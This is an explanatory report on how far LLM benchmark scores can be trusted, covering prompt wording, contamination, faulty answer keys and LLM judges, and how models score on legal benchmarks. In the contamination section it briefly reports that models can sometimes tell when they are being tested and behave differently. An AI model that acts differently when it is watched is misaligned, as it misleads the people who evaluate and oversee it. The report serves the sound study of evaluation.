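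Some of this instability comes from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, wording the instructions for each benchmark in 12 ways. One common grading method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. With this method, Google's Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the wording. When the models replied freely and an LLM judge compared each reply with the correct answer, the standard deviation of Gemma's scores across the 12 wordings fell from 28 points to half a point.

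The rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues compared them using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For four openly available models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings from different wordings rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the grading script already recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable under both methods.

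This is good evidence that rigid grading exaggerates the problem, but some of the problem remains. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50 when the judge did the grading. Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade a sample of the replies. All 12 wordings led to the same verdict for 73% of the questions, but at least one wording changed the verdict for the other 27%. These changes can cancel out in an average score, but a tenant who asks a question once could still get a wrong answer because of how they worded it.

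### Whether newer models are steadier

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered test questions by adding typing errors, extra spaces and stray quotation marks, or by paraphrasing the text. They checked samples to make sure that the correct answer stayed the same. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to words or spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3 points. Typing errors alone lowered Claude's score on MMLU by about 2%. Claude was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, but the changes still lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without such reasoning.

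They also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results came from wording. If a model gets each version of each question either right (1) or wrong (0), the variance of these results splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded four ways. It gets all four versions of one question right and two versions of the other. Its average scores on the two questions are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance of 0.1875.

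In *Brittlebench*, wording explained about half of the variance in scores for most of the openly available models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The commercial models varied less overall, so even a large share of their variance may be a small problem. Each version also ran only once, so the figures include some random variation unrelated to wording. On MMLU and GPQA, however, wording explained more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation and conclude that differences between models on these tests increasingly reflect how well they cope with messy text.

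Both commercial models are at least a year old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones in November 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, they averaged 86%. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

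Arithmetic partly explains a drop of this kind. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The five leading models solved every family at least once, so they had the necessary ability but were inconsistent. Across all 18 models, the rate of solving a family at least once exceeded the rate of solving it consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

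The results do not show how often these models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These matter less to a service that handles only text, but they would matter to the legal-aid office if tenants sent photographs of their eviction notices. The exam also doesn't vary the layout of answer options, so it can't show whether a current model would repeat OPT's collapse on HellaSwag. It does show that a high score on one attempt is still a poor guide to consistency.

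A deployer can remedy this by asking each question several times and in several wordings, and reporting the worst results as well as the average. The office could take 50 real messages, add the kinds of errors tenants make, and count how many get a correct reply every time.

### Too few questions

A score also depends on which questions happened to be in the test. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 housing-law questions correctly, or 85%. The usual 95% interval for its true rate on questions of that kind is:

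0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.85 ± 0.05

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Halving this margin of error would take four times as many questions, and reducing it to one percentage point would take about 4,900.

Suppose a rival gets 176 of the same 200 questions right, or 88%. Because both models answered the same questions, the fairest way to compare them is to use the questions on which they differed. If only the rival was right on ten and only the first model on four, the 95% interval for the three-point difference runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The rival is probably better, but the interval includes zero, so the result is not conclusive. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would discard information and widen the margin to nearly seven points either way.

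The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about each of 20 leases provide less evidence than 200 questions that are each about a different lease, because a model that misreads a lease may get all ten of its questions wrong. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. Leaked answers or an unusual prompt can move a score by ten points without widening the interval.

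### Answers in the training data

Popular benchmarks are on the web, where developers collect training text. Contamination occurs when test items or their answers end up in the training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes less direct routes as well. A new test may draw on old source material. A model asked how courts decided certain eviction cases, for example, might remember the published judgments. New questions can also follow such a familiar pattern that a model answers them without the intended reasoning.

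Memorisation is sometimes useful, as when a chatbot has memorised the state eviction statute it needs. But if it has memorised a test's answer key, we can learn little from its score about how it will handle a question that isn't on the test.

Contamination is hard for outsiders to detect. They can rarely search the training data, and as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, paraphrased test items escape a search for matching text yet still raise scores. Testers can instead examine the model's behaviour, for example by hiding one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it, which some commercial models have done. They can also check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which found that no existing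 method works reliably for every kind of contamination and model.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, estimated how much contamination can raise scores, using results from 74 small models that other researchers had deliberately trained with known amounts of leaked material. They compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, then subtracted the difference shown by a model trained without the leaked material. Training on the test questions gave models an average advantage of about 19 points on the original wording. Two models trained only on a benchmark's legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage. Accidental contamination probably has a smaller effect, because the leaked questions are a tiny part of a huge training set.

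The standard remedy is to write new questions or keep some private. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of theirs. However, outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Bean and colleagues also recommend adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions leak more often than hard ones written by specialists, so the hard ones stay useful longer. This is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements to support it.

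Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions. If they keep every change that raises a model's GSM8K score and drop the others, the model will gradually come to suit GSM8K. Xiao and Cheng's comparison would probably miss this, because a model tuned to a style of question does well on paraphrases in the same style. Fresh questions from another source are a better check. Bean and colleagues mention that models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to GSM8K. They consider contamination the likely cause, though tuning could produce the same drop.

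Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. This matters most for tests of safety and honesty, where good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Wrong keys and flattering reports

Some answer keys contain errors. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level questions, were likely wrong. If so, someone who knew every correct answer would score only about 70% on those questions. A much higher score would be a reason to suspect that a model had been exposed to the answer key.

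Errors in the answer key also narrow the gaps between models' scores. Suppose one model truly answers 90% of questions correctly and another 50%, and a random 30% of the key's answers are wrong. If the models' mistakes never match the key's, they will score 63% and 35%. The better model stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 28.

In law, an answer key can also become wrong after publication. If a legislature extends a notice period from three days to ten, a model that applies the new rule loses a point. A sensible check is to have a second expert review the questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

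A correct score can still mislead if the developer picked it from many. Suppose ten prompts are equally good on average, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will typically be nearly four points above the average, even though that prompt is no better than the others. Gemini Ultra's two MMLU scores showed how much a prompting method can add. Hua and colleagues note that labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four models on ARC-Challenge.

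Some developers gain more from this freedom than others. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four models on seven tasks, using five ways of asking for the answer in a particular format, and found that sensitivity differed sharply between models. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact prompt, the settings, the order of the items, the number of prompts tried and how the results were combined. If a vendor reports one figure without these details, a buyer cannot tell whether the result is typical or lucky.

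### When a model does the grading

LLM judges solve the problem of rigid grading but introduce errors of their own. When testers check a judge against experts on a sample of answers, simple agreement can be deceptive if most of the answers are good. Imagine that a housing lawyer and a judge each pass 90 of 100 replies to tenants, and agree on 88 of the 100. If they had graded independently, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

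κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 0.33 is low. In this example, the judge passed six of the ten replies that the lawyer rejected. Those six matter more to the legal-aid office than the 84 replies that both passed.

Model judges do best when they have a correct answer to compare with. Hua and colleagues found that their judge, a Gemini model, closely matched the majority verdict of human graders. When they replaced it with a GPT model, each tested model's average score on ARC-Challenge changed by less than one point. But checking whether a reply means "option C" is much easier than deciding whether a page of legal advice is sound, so success at the first task is weak evidence of success at the second.

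Model judges have more room for bias when answers are open-ended. Romanou and colleagues cite several studies in which judges preferred their own text. Judges also tend to favour longer answers, and may prefer one of two answers because of its position. To reduce these biases, testers can swap the order and grade again, use a judge from a different developer than the model under test, or combine several judges, as the medical suite MedHELM does with its jury of models. Combining judges helps less if they share a bias, such as a tendency to favour confident prose.

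Experts aren't a perfect standard either. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a computing education study in which 28 graders using the same rubric barely agreed with one another, and were inconsistent when they graded the same work again. In a British examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. The office should therefore have at least two lawyers grade the same sample before it tests a judge. If the lawyers disagree on a fifth of the replies, a judge can't match both, and the lawyers may need a clearer rubric before the test.

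### When rankings survive

Flaws that affect all models about equally, such as a few wrong entries in an answer key, can leave a ranking intact. The best evidence for this comes from Xiao and Cheng, who ranked 47 publicly released models on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, once with the original wording and once with paraphrases. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was still 0.972. Of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three showed a clear advantage from contamination on both checks.

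They also showed that their method could detect a distorted ranking. They added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K leaderboard, and when they switched to paraphrased questions, one of those models fell 17 places and another fell ten. But the evidence covers only models from 2024 or earlier, and a developer could defeat the method by training on paraphrases as well. Because the method looks for differences between models, it also cannot detect contamination that all of them share equally.

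The finding is compatible with *Brittlebench*, where a single change to the questions altered the order of six openly available models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues counted any change in order, even two neighbours trading places, and a correlation across 47 models of very different ability can stay close to 1 while the top three swap positions. The defence is therefore strongest when a flaw affects all candidates about equally and the gaps between them are large. It is weak when leading models have similar scores, particularly if one of them performs badly in the chosen format, was trained on the questions, or comes from the same developer as the judge.

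Even if leaked questions have added ten points to every model's score, the legal-aid office can still pick the best model. But a model that scored 85% would be right only about 75% of the time, so the office would give wrong answers to one tenant in four instead of the roughly one in seven it had planned for.

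## How do models score on legal tasks?

In the autumn of 2026, one company published results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on three legal benchmarks. The model scored 88% on short questions with known answers, 55% on legal research and 27% on producing finished documents of the kind a junior lawyer hands to a partner. The scores fall partly because the work gets harder and partly because the rules for passing get stricter. The legal-aid office's view of the model would depend heavily on which figure its vendor quoted.

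### The bar exam

The best-known legal score is still GPT-4's result on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use to license lawyers. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions, write essays and draft documents from supplied materials. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated exam, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) found almost the same total for GPT-4, about 297, which was enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. The model averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts. The researchers' affiliations included Casetext, a legal-software company.

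A percentile depends on who else sat the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score reached the 90th percentile only in approximate conversions based on February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and as a group they score much lower than candidates in general. According to Tech Brew (2024), he estimated that GPT-4 would be in the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays when compared with a recent July group. When Martínez compared it only with people who had passed, it fell to about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

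The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject the lower estimate, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute is over the comparison group, not whether GPT-4 passed, and the right group depends on the question. A client chooses among people who passed, so the comparison with that group is the most relevant one for a client. Martínez points out that essays make up half of the exam. They resemble a lawyer's written work more than the multiple-choice questions do, and on them GPT-4 did worse than roughly 85% of those who had qualified.

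GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentiles are weak evidence about current models. But vendors still compare their products with "lawyers", and those comparisons also depend on which lawyers and which tasks they use. Martínez also thinks the exam is likely to overstate a model's ability relative to human lawyers. This is plausible, because candidates have to memorise many rules for the exam that they could look up in practice.

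### Short questions

LegalBench, from which HELM Lite took five tasks, tests much smaller pieces of legal reasoning. A Stanford-led group of lawyers and computer scientists released it in 2023. Its 162 tasks contain more than 200,000 examples, according to Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. The tasks cover six kinds of reasoning: spotting the legal issue in a set of facts, recalling a rule, applying it, stating the outcome, interpreting a text such as a contract clause, and understanding how a legal argument works.

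In one task, the model classifies trademarks. American courts place marks on a scale from generic words, which get no protection, to fanciful ones, which were invented for the product. An item might ask about "Kodak" for cameras, and the correct answer would be "fanciful". The prompt contains a few solved examples, and for most tasks a script checks whether the reply exactly matches the answer key. Harvey found that modern chat models often fail this check because they answer in a sentence, such as "the mark is fanciful". When Harvey tested its own model, it forced the replies into a fixed form and left out one task that needs grading by hand.

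Current models have nearly saturated *LegalBench*. On Vals AI's leaderboard of 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56%, and the model in 38th place scored 84.07%. The top 38 included a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025, so eighteen months of rapid progress had added about four points.

Vals AI uses about 200 examples per task, or around 30,000 questions in total, so random variation in which questions were selected should move a score by only a few tenths of a point. The 1.3-point gap between first and fifth place is therefore probably not just luck. But the top two models are only 0.05 points apart, and a change in prompt wording can easily move a score by more than 1.3 points. The legal-aid office could use LegalBench to reject a model that scored 60%, but not to choose among the 38.

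### Legal research

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tests work closer to what lawyers ordinarily do. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, based on research problems that come up in their practice. The model works as an agent, meaning it takes many steps with software tools before it answers. It has up to three hours per question to search case law and the web, open documents and store what it finds.

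In one published question, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer. A finance company buys them and leases them to the haulier for 60 months. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and its trustee refuses to honour the warranty. The lease requires the haulier to pay whatever happens. Can the haulier stop paying, and is the finance company responsible for the trailers?

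One of the published model answers is no to both. To reach it, the model has to identify the arrangement as a "finance lease" under Virginia's commercial code, without being told to look for one. The arrangement qualifies because the finance company only supplied the money and the haulier received a copy of the purchase contract before signing. A business that has accepted goods under such a lease must keep paying even if they break.

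Each question has a rubric listing between one and 31 points that the answer must contain, 9.35 on average, and an LLM judge checks for them. The headline score is the all-pass rate, the share of questions on which a model's answer contains every required point. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, followed by three models with 55.29%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 208 questions, on which the leader got 116 fully right and the next three got 115 each. The standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the four models are statistically tied.

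The test separates models that LegalBench cannot tell apart.

| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% | 54.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.40% | 20.67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.97% | 55.29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.86% | 18.27% |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39% | 47.12% |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Flash are a tenth of a point apart on LegalBench's short questions but 37 points apart on the research test. Grok 4.7 scores lower than Gemini 3 Flash on LegalBench and far higher on the research test. Part of the difference between the two sets of results may come from how well the models use tools, which LegalBench doesn't test.

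Results also vary by area of law. The average all-pass rate across all 91 models was 48.8% on health law and 15.9% on family law, where the best model got ten of 22 questions fully right. The eight areas do not include housing, so the legal-aid office would have to guess whether scores on eviction questions would be closer to those for health law or family law. Of the types of reasoning Vals AI labelled, the hardest was reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree or rules that differ between states. Models averaged 20.7% on these questions, against 28.4% on the whole test, and every model scored lower on them than on the rest.

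### Finished documents

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests whether a model can produce a document that a partner could review. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, released 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 rubric criteria. For each task, the model gets an instruction of about 50 words, written as a partner might brief an associate, and a folder of client files, only some of which are relevant.

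One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which let the other party cancel or change the contract if the company gets a new owner. The model has to find these clauses in a data room that holds eight important contracts and other papers, assess the risk, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The files contain nine planted legal issues, which the rubric divides into 57 criteria. An easy criterion is whether the memo notes that a particular licence stops being exclusive after a sale, and a harder one is whether it reconciles contracts that define "change of control" differently.

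The 1,250 tasks are public, which helps a law firm judge whether they resemble its work, but developers can also train models on them. The main leaderboards therefore use a separate set of 120 private tasks. The best scores on the private tasks rose quickly in 2026.

| Published | Tester | Best model | All-pass rate | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Harvey | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | not given |
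| 7 July | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| 19 November | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08% | 96.30% |

The first row comes from *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the second from *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and the third from *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (Vals AI). The models surely improved over those six months, but the table can't show by how much because the test changed too. Artificial Analysis gave the models its own simpler tools and used one LLM judge, while Vals AI kept Harvey's tools and used two judges. Before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met. If each criterion was in a different task, one task in seven had been impossible to pass.

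Vals AI had also found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, so it fixed the software to show them the edits they were supposed to grade.

Such details can matter as much as the choice of model. On another benchmark of corporate legal work, Harvey used its own tools to run Kimi K3 and measured 67.5%, against a published 58.8%. The same tools raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2. In the November table, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models available, passed only 5% of the tasks, although its predecessor had led in July. The cause may be similar, but Vals AI doesn't explain the drop, and a law firm shouldn't conclude from it that the newer model is worse at law.

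Costs are harder to predict than quality. The best model in May cost about $51 per task and took 22 minutes. In November the best model cost $10.55 per task, while Meta's Muse Ember came second with a score of 25% and cost 12 cents per task.

### Who runs the test

Harvey, which wrote the tasks and controls the private set, has a stake in these results because it sells software to law firms and has trained its own model, Tenet. It trained Tenet on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as the benchmark. Harvey reports that Tenet passes nine percentage points more of the private tasks than Kimi K3, the model Harvey started from, and ranks second. The comparison combines Harvey's run of Tenet with Vals AI's figures for other models. Keeping the tasks private prevents a model from memorising answers, but it can't show how much of Tenet's gain comes from learning how to satisfy this kind of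 rubric. Harvey also reports gains on two other companies' benchmarks that Tenet had not seen in training, which suggests that some of the improvement is more general.

The developers of competing models are also involved. Grupen and colleagues thank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, for contributing to the benchmark. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, OpenAI is also an investor in Harvey, and Harvey's new model is meant to replace OpenAI's in Harvey's product. Vals AI's judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they do not seem to have favoured those companies' models much, since the newest models from both ranked well below the leaders.

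A company that sells specialised models can benefit from low scores for general ones, which is a reason to check the results. Anyone willing to run the public tasks and have lawyers read the output can check them.

### How 96% becomes 27%

The gap between the two figures for Gemini 4 Argon arises mostly because probabilities multiply, as they do with repeated tries at one question. A model that meets each of n independent criteria with probability p meets all of them with probability pⁿ. The 1,250 tasks have 75,000 criteria in total, or about 60 per task.

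| Criteria met | Chance of passing a task with 60 criteria |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 98% | 30% |
| 99% | 55% |
| 99.5% | 74% |

A model that went from meeting 98% of criteria to meeting 99% would improve only slightly on that measure, but its all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which it meets every criterion, would almost double. The best all-pass rate fits this pattern, as it nearly doubled between July and November while the share of criteria missed fell from 6.4% to 3.7%.

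The formula predicts that a model meeting 96.3% of criteria would pass about 10% of tasks, but Vals AI measured 27%. Misses may cluster, so that a model gets everything right on some tasks and several things wrong on others. But the tasks also differ in length. If half had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60, and a model meeting 96.3% of them independently would pass 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones. Its overall pass rate would be about 25%, close to the measured figure even without clustering.

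Rubric length also makes all-pass rates from different benchmarks hard to compare. With nine or ten criteria, as on Legal Research Bench, the same 96.3% would give an all-pass rate of about 70%. So the drop from 55% to 27% between the two benchmarks doesn't show that drafting is twice as hard as research. Gemini 4 Argon may even have met a larger share of the criteria on the drafting tasks.

Very large legal matters are harder for models by either measure. Harvey found that no standard model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria on a version of the benchmark where one task can involve up to 80 million tokens of documents, the equivalent of several hundred long books.

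Long rubrics magnify grading errors too. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer has met. A perfect document graded on 60 criteria would then pass all of them only 55% of the time. Errors in the other direction would let faulty documents pass. Judges may be more prone to this second kind of error when they assess legal analysis as a whole. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers had language models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o then graded the written answers using the official criteria and the correct analysis. Its marks were far higher than the human examiners', mainly for the answers' logic and use of legal provisions.

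GPT-4o is an old model, and Harvey's method makes the judge's job easier by asking narrow yes-or-no questions about each document. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells a competing legal assistant and has its own benchmark, objects that such questions can miss what an experienced lawyer would notice. An answer might cite a real case that doesn't support the point, or name the right doctrine and misapply it. Good criteria can catch some of these mistakes, but only those the rubric's writer foresaw. All-pass grading therefore penalises omissions strictly but can still pass answers that contain invented or misused material.

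### Is all-or-nothing too strict?

Grupen and colleagues defend the rule with the example of a deal memo that finds eight of ten risks. They argue that the memo isn't 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. Vals AI similarly argues that a legal research answer that reads well but leaves out a critical point can be more dangerous than one that is plainly wrong.

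This is convincing for serious omissions. But Harvey's criteria also cover formatting, so a memo that covers every risk but has one wrongly formatted section fails just like a memo that omits a liability. Vals AI's research rubrics suit the rule better because they include only points that a correct answer must contain.

The rule also takes no account of a lawyer's review before the draft goes out. Gemini 4 Argon missed 3.7% of criteria, or about two in a task with 60. If a lawyer can find and fix those two faults in half an hour, a draft that fails the benchmark might still save most of a day. The time saved depends on the kind of fault. A wrong date is easy to correct when the source is cited beside it, but a lawyer may have to reread all eight contracts to be sure the memo hasn't left out a risk.

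For supervised drafting, a firm would learn more by comparing the time its lawyers need to bring a draft up to standard with the time they need to write it themselves. Its lawyers could also mark the critical criteria in advance, and the firm could report how often a draft meets all of them. This all-pass rate would suit the legal-aid office even better, because its chatbot answers tenants directly and no lawyer will add a missing court date. But a reply to a tenant might have only four or five critical points. A model that met each of five critical points 99% of the time would meet all of them in about 95% of replies.

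Neither Harvey's published results nor Vals AI's leaderboard includes a score for lawyers on the same tasks. Even an associate with a 97% chance of meeting each of 60 independent criteria would meet them all, and so pass, only 16% of the time. Without a human score for comparison, readers can't tell from Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27% whether it is worse than the people who do this work now.

### When experts compare answers

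The strongest evidence in the models' favour includes a comparison with humans. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, asked 16 professors of contract law to write questions that students bring to office hours, and chose 40, split equally among cases or statutes, legal doctrines, hypothetical facts and policy. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40, as did NotebookLM, a Google product that could consult the course textbook.

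The professors then saw pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. When one answer came from a professor and the other from an AI system, they chose the AI answer 75.33% of the time. All 16 professors preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. They could also flag an answer as harmful to learning. On average, they flagged 3.53% of the AI systems' answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers, although the rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to nearly 40%.

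Style doesn't seem to explain the result. Longer answers won more often, but the researchers had told the systems to keep to the length of the professors' sample answers, ideally about 90 words. The researchers also predicted the winner of each comparison from length, clarity, structure and similar features, and the AI systems won more often than predicted. Professors who judged the same pair of answers tended to agree, most of all on policy questions, which have no single correct answer. This suggests the professors applied a shared standard and that the AI answers met it.

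The conditions favoured the models in one respect, because the professors had about three minutes per answer and were told not to do research, as in real office hours. With an hour and a library, the professors would presumably have done better, though the models might have too. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and a disproportionate number taught at top-ranked schools. The study measured which answers experts preferred, not whether students learned more from them. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Julian Nyarko, who led the research, says the team is not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors. His laboratory works with industry and is among the contributors to Harvey's benchmark.

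Two reports by Vals AI compared AI products with lawyers. The first, in February 2025, covered seven tasks, including summarising documents, extracting data from them and marking up contracts. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists products from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow, which Vals AI compared with lawyers from a legal-services company. Harvey's product led, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

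The second report, in October 2025, tested ChatGPT and three specialised research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about US law. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that all four scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of one another. Counsel Stack came first. The specialised tools did better than ChatGPT overall, but by so little that a firm with a ChatGPT subscription might reasonably question whether they are worth paying for. The test didn't include the largest vendors' products, so the results can't be extended to them.

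These findings are compatible with low all-pass rates because a comparison only shows which answer is better. Suppose a full answer needs five points, and on every question the model gives four and the lawyer three. The model wins every comparison but has an all-pass rate of zero. Something like this happened in May 2026, when Salinas and colleagues extended their study to newer models, with an LLM judge in place of the professors. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, well above the average professor. That same week, Harvey reported that the same model had passed 7.1% of Harvey's private tasks. A model has dozens of chances to leave something out of a memo on eight contracts, but only a few in a 90-word explanation of contract law.

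The legal-aid office's work involves both. Most of its replies would be short explanations, and the evidence for those is encouraging, but a tenant also needs to know where to go for help. In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), the models explained the law better than they referred people to local services, and they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referrals. The office could fix much of this by giving the chatbot a current list of local services.

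## How do models handle local law, missing facts and citations?

The question about the refrigerated trailers gives the model every fact it needs, including the length of the lease. Multiple-choice exam questions also supply the possible answers, and a model can sometimes pick the right one without seeing the question. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from three MMLU law subjects and left only the four answer options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right option 65.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% when it saw the questions. It may have memorised some of these old questions, or the right options may sound more like law than the wrong ones. Neither would help it advise a tenant, who offers no answer options and usually leaves out some of the facts.

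### When facts are missing

Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, shows why a quick answer can be wrong with the example of a driver caught speeding on a Singapore expressway who asks an AI assistant what penalty to expect. The penalty depends on the type of vehicle, the speed and the driver's existing demerit points. A model that names a fine straight away is in effect guessing all three. Its answer might suit a car driver with a clean record, but a lorry driver one offence away from losing a licence would get the same confident reply. A careful model would ask for the three facts before applying the rule.

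The example comes from the launch of SG-LegalClarify. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built this benchmark with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions in ten areas of Singapore law, including employment, property and family law. They left one or more necessary facts out of 760 questions and paired each of these with a complete version, which makes 1,860 scenarios. The model being tested can put questions to a program that plays the person seeking advice. Three language models then grade its answer against 12,546 criteria written by experts, or six to seven per scenario. The criteria cover whether the model spots the legal issue, recalls the rule, applies it to the facts and reaches the right conclusion.

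Both versions of a pair have the same law and facts, so a lower score on the incomplete version shows how much worse a model does when it has to ask for missing facts. The overall results for 19 models were as follows.

| Mandatory criteria met | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| Average of all 19 | 53.8% | 63.0% |

Without web search, the models asked no questions in about 39% of the incomplete scenarios (roughly 300 of the 760) and asked needless questions in about 28% of the complete ones. On average, they asked about only 39% of the missing facts that the experts considered relevant.

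If 50 of every 100 messages to the legal-aid office lack a necessary fact, a typical model from the study would immediately answer about 20 of those and 36 of the 50 complete ones. More than a third of its immediate answers would then be based on incomplete information, and a tenant couldn't tell from the reply whether hers was one of them. If 80 of the 100 messages were incomplete, which may be closer to the truth for people describing an eviction, the share would be about two thirds.

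Asking about every missing fact also does not guarantee a correct answer. Sehwag reports that, in the trials with web search where a model did this, it reached the correct legal conclusion in 55.6%, a wrong one in 32.1% and none in the other 12.3%. These trials were probably easier than average, since a model is more likely to ask for everything when only one fact is missing. The models' difficulty must therefore be largely with the law. Even with web search, they met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the right rule.

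Unlike the simulated user, a real client may not know the facts. A tenant may be sure she paid on time when the bank record shows she paid a week late. *DLawBench* (2026) addresses this problem with 461 Chinese and US court cases, in which 25 annotators separated what the parties claimed from what the court found. They rewrote the claims as a client might tell them, in the first person and in everyday language, and each case comes in four narrative styles. A tester can then see whether a model questions the client's story or bases its advice on it.

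### Local and recent law

Singapore's law grew out of English common law but has its own statutes, so a model that handles common law well can still get Singapore's rule wrong. Researchers elsewhere have started to write tests for their own legal systems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) uses 1,042 questions that experts validated. The easier ones cover basics such as which authority has the power to decide a matter, and the harder ones involve conflicts between rules. For open questions, the experts wrote reference answers that set out the issue, the rule, its application and the conclusion.

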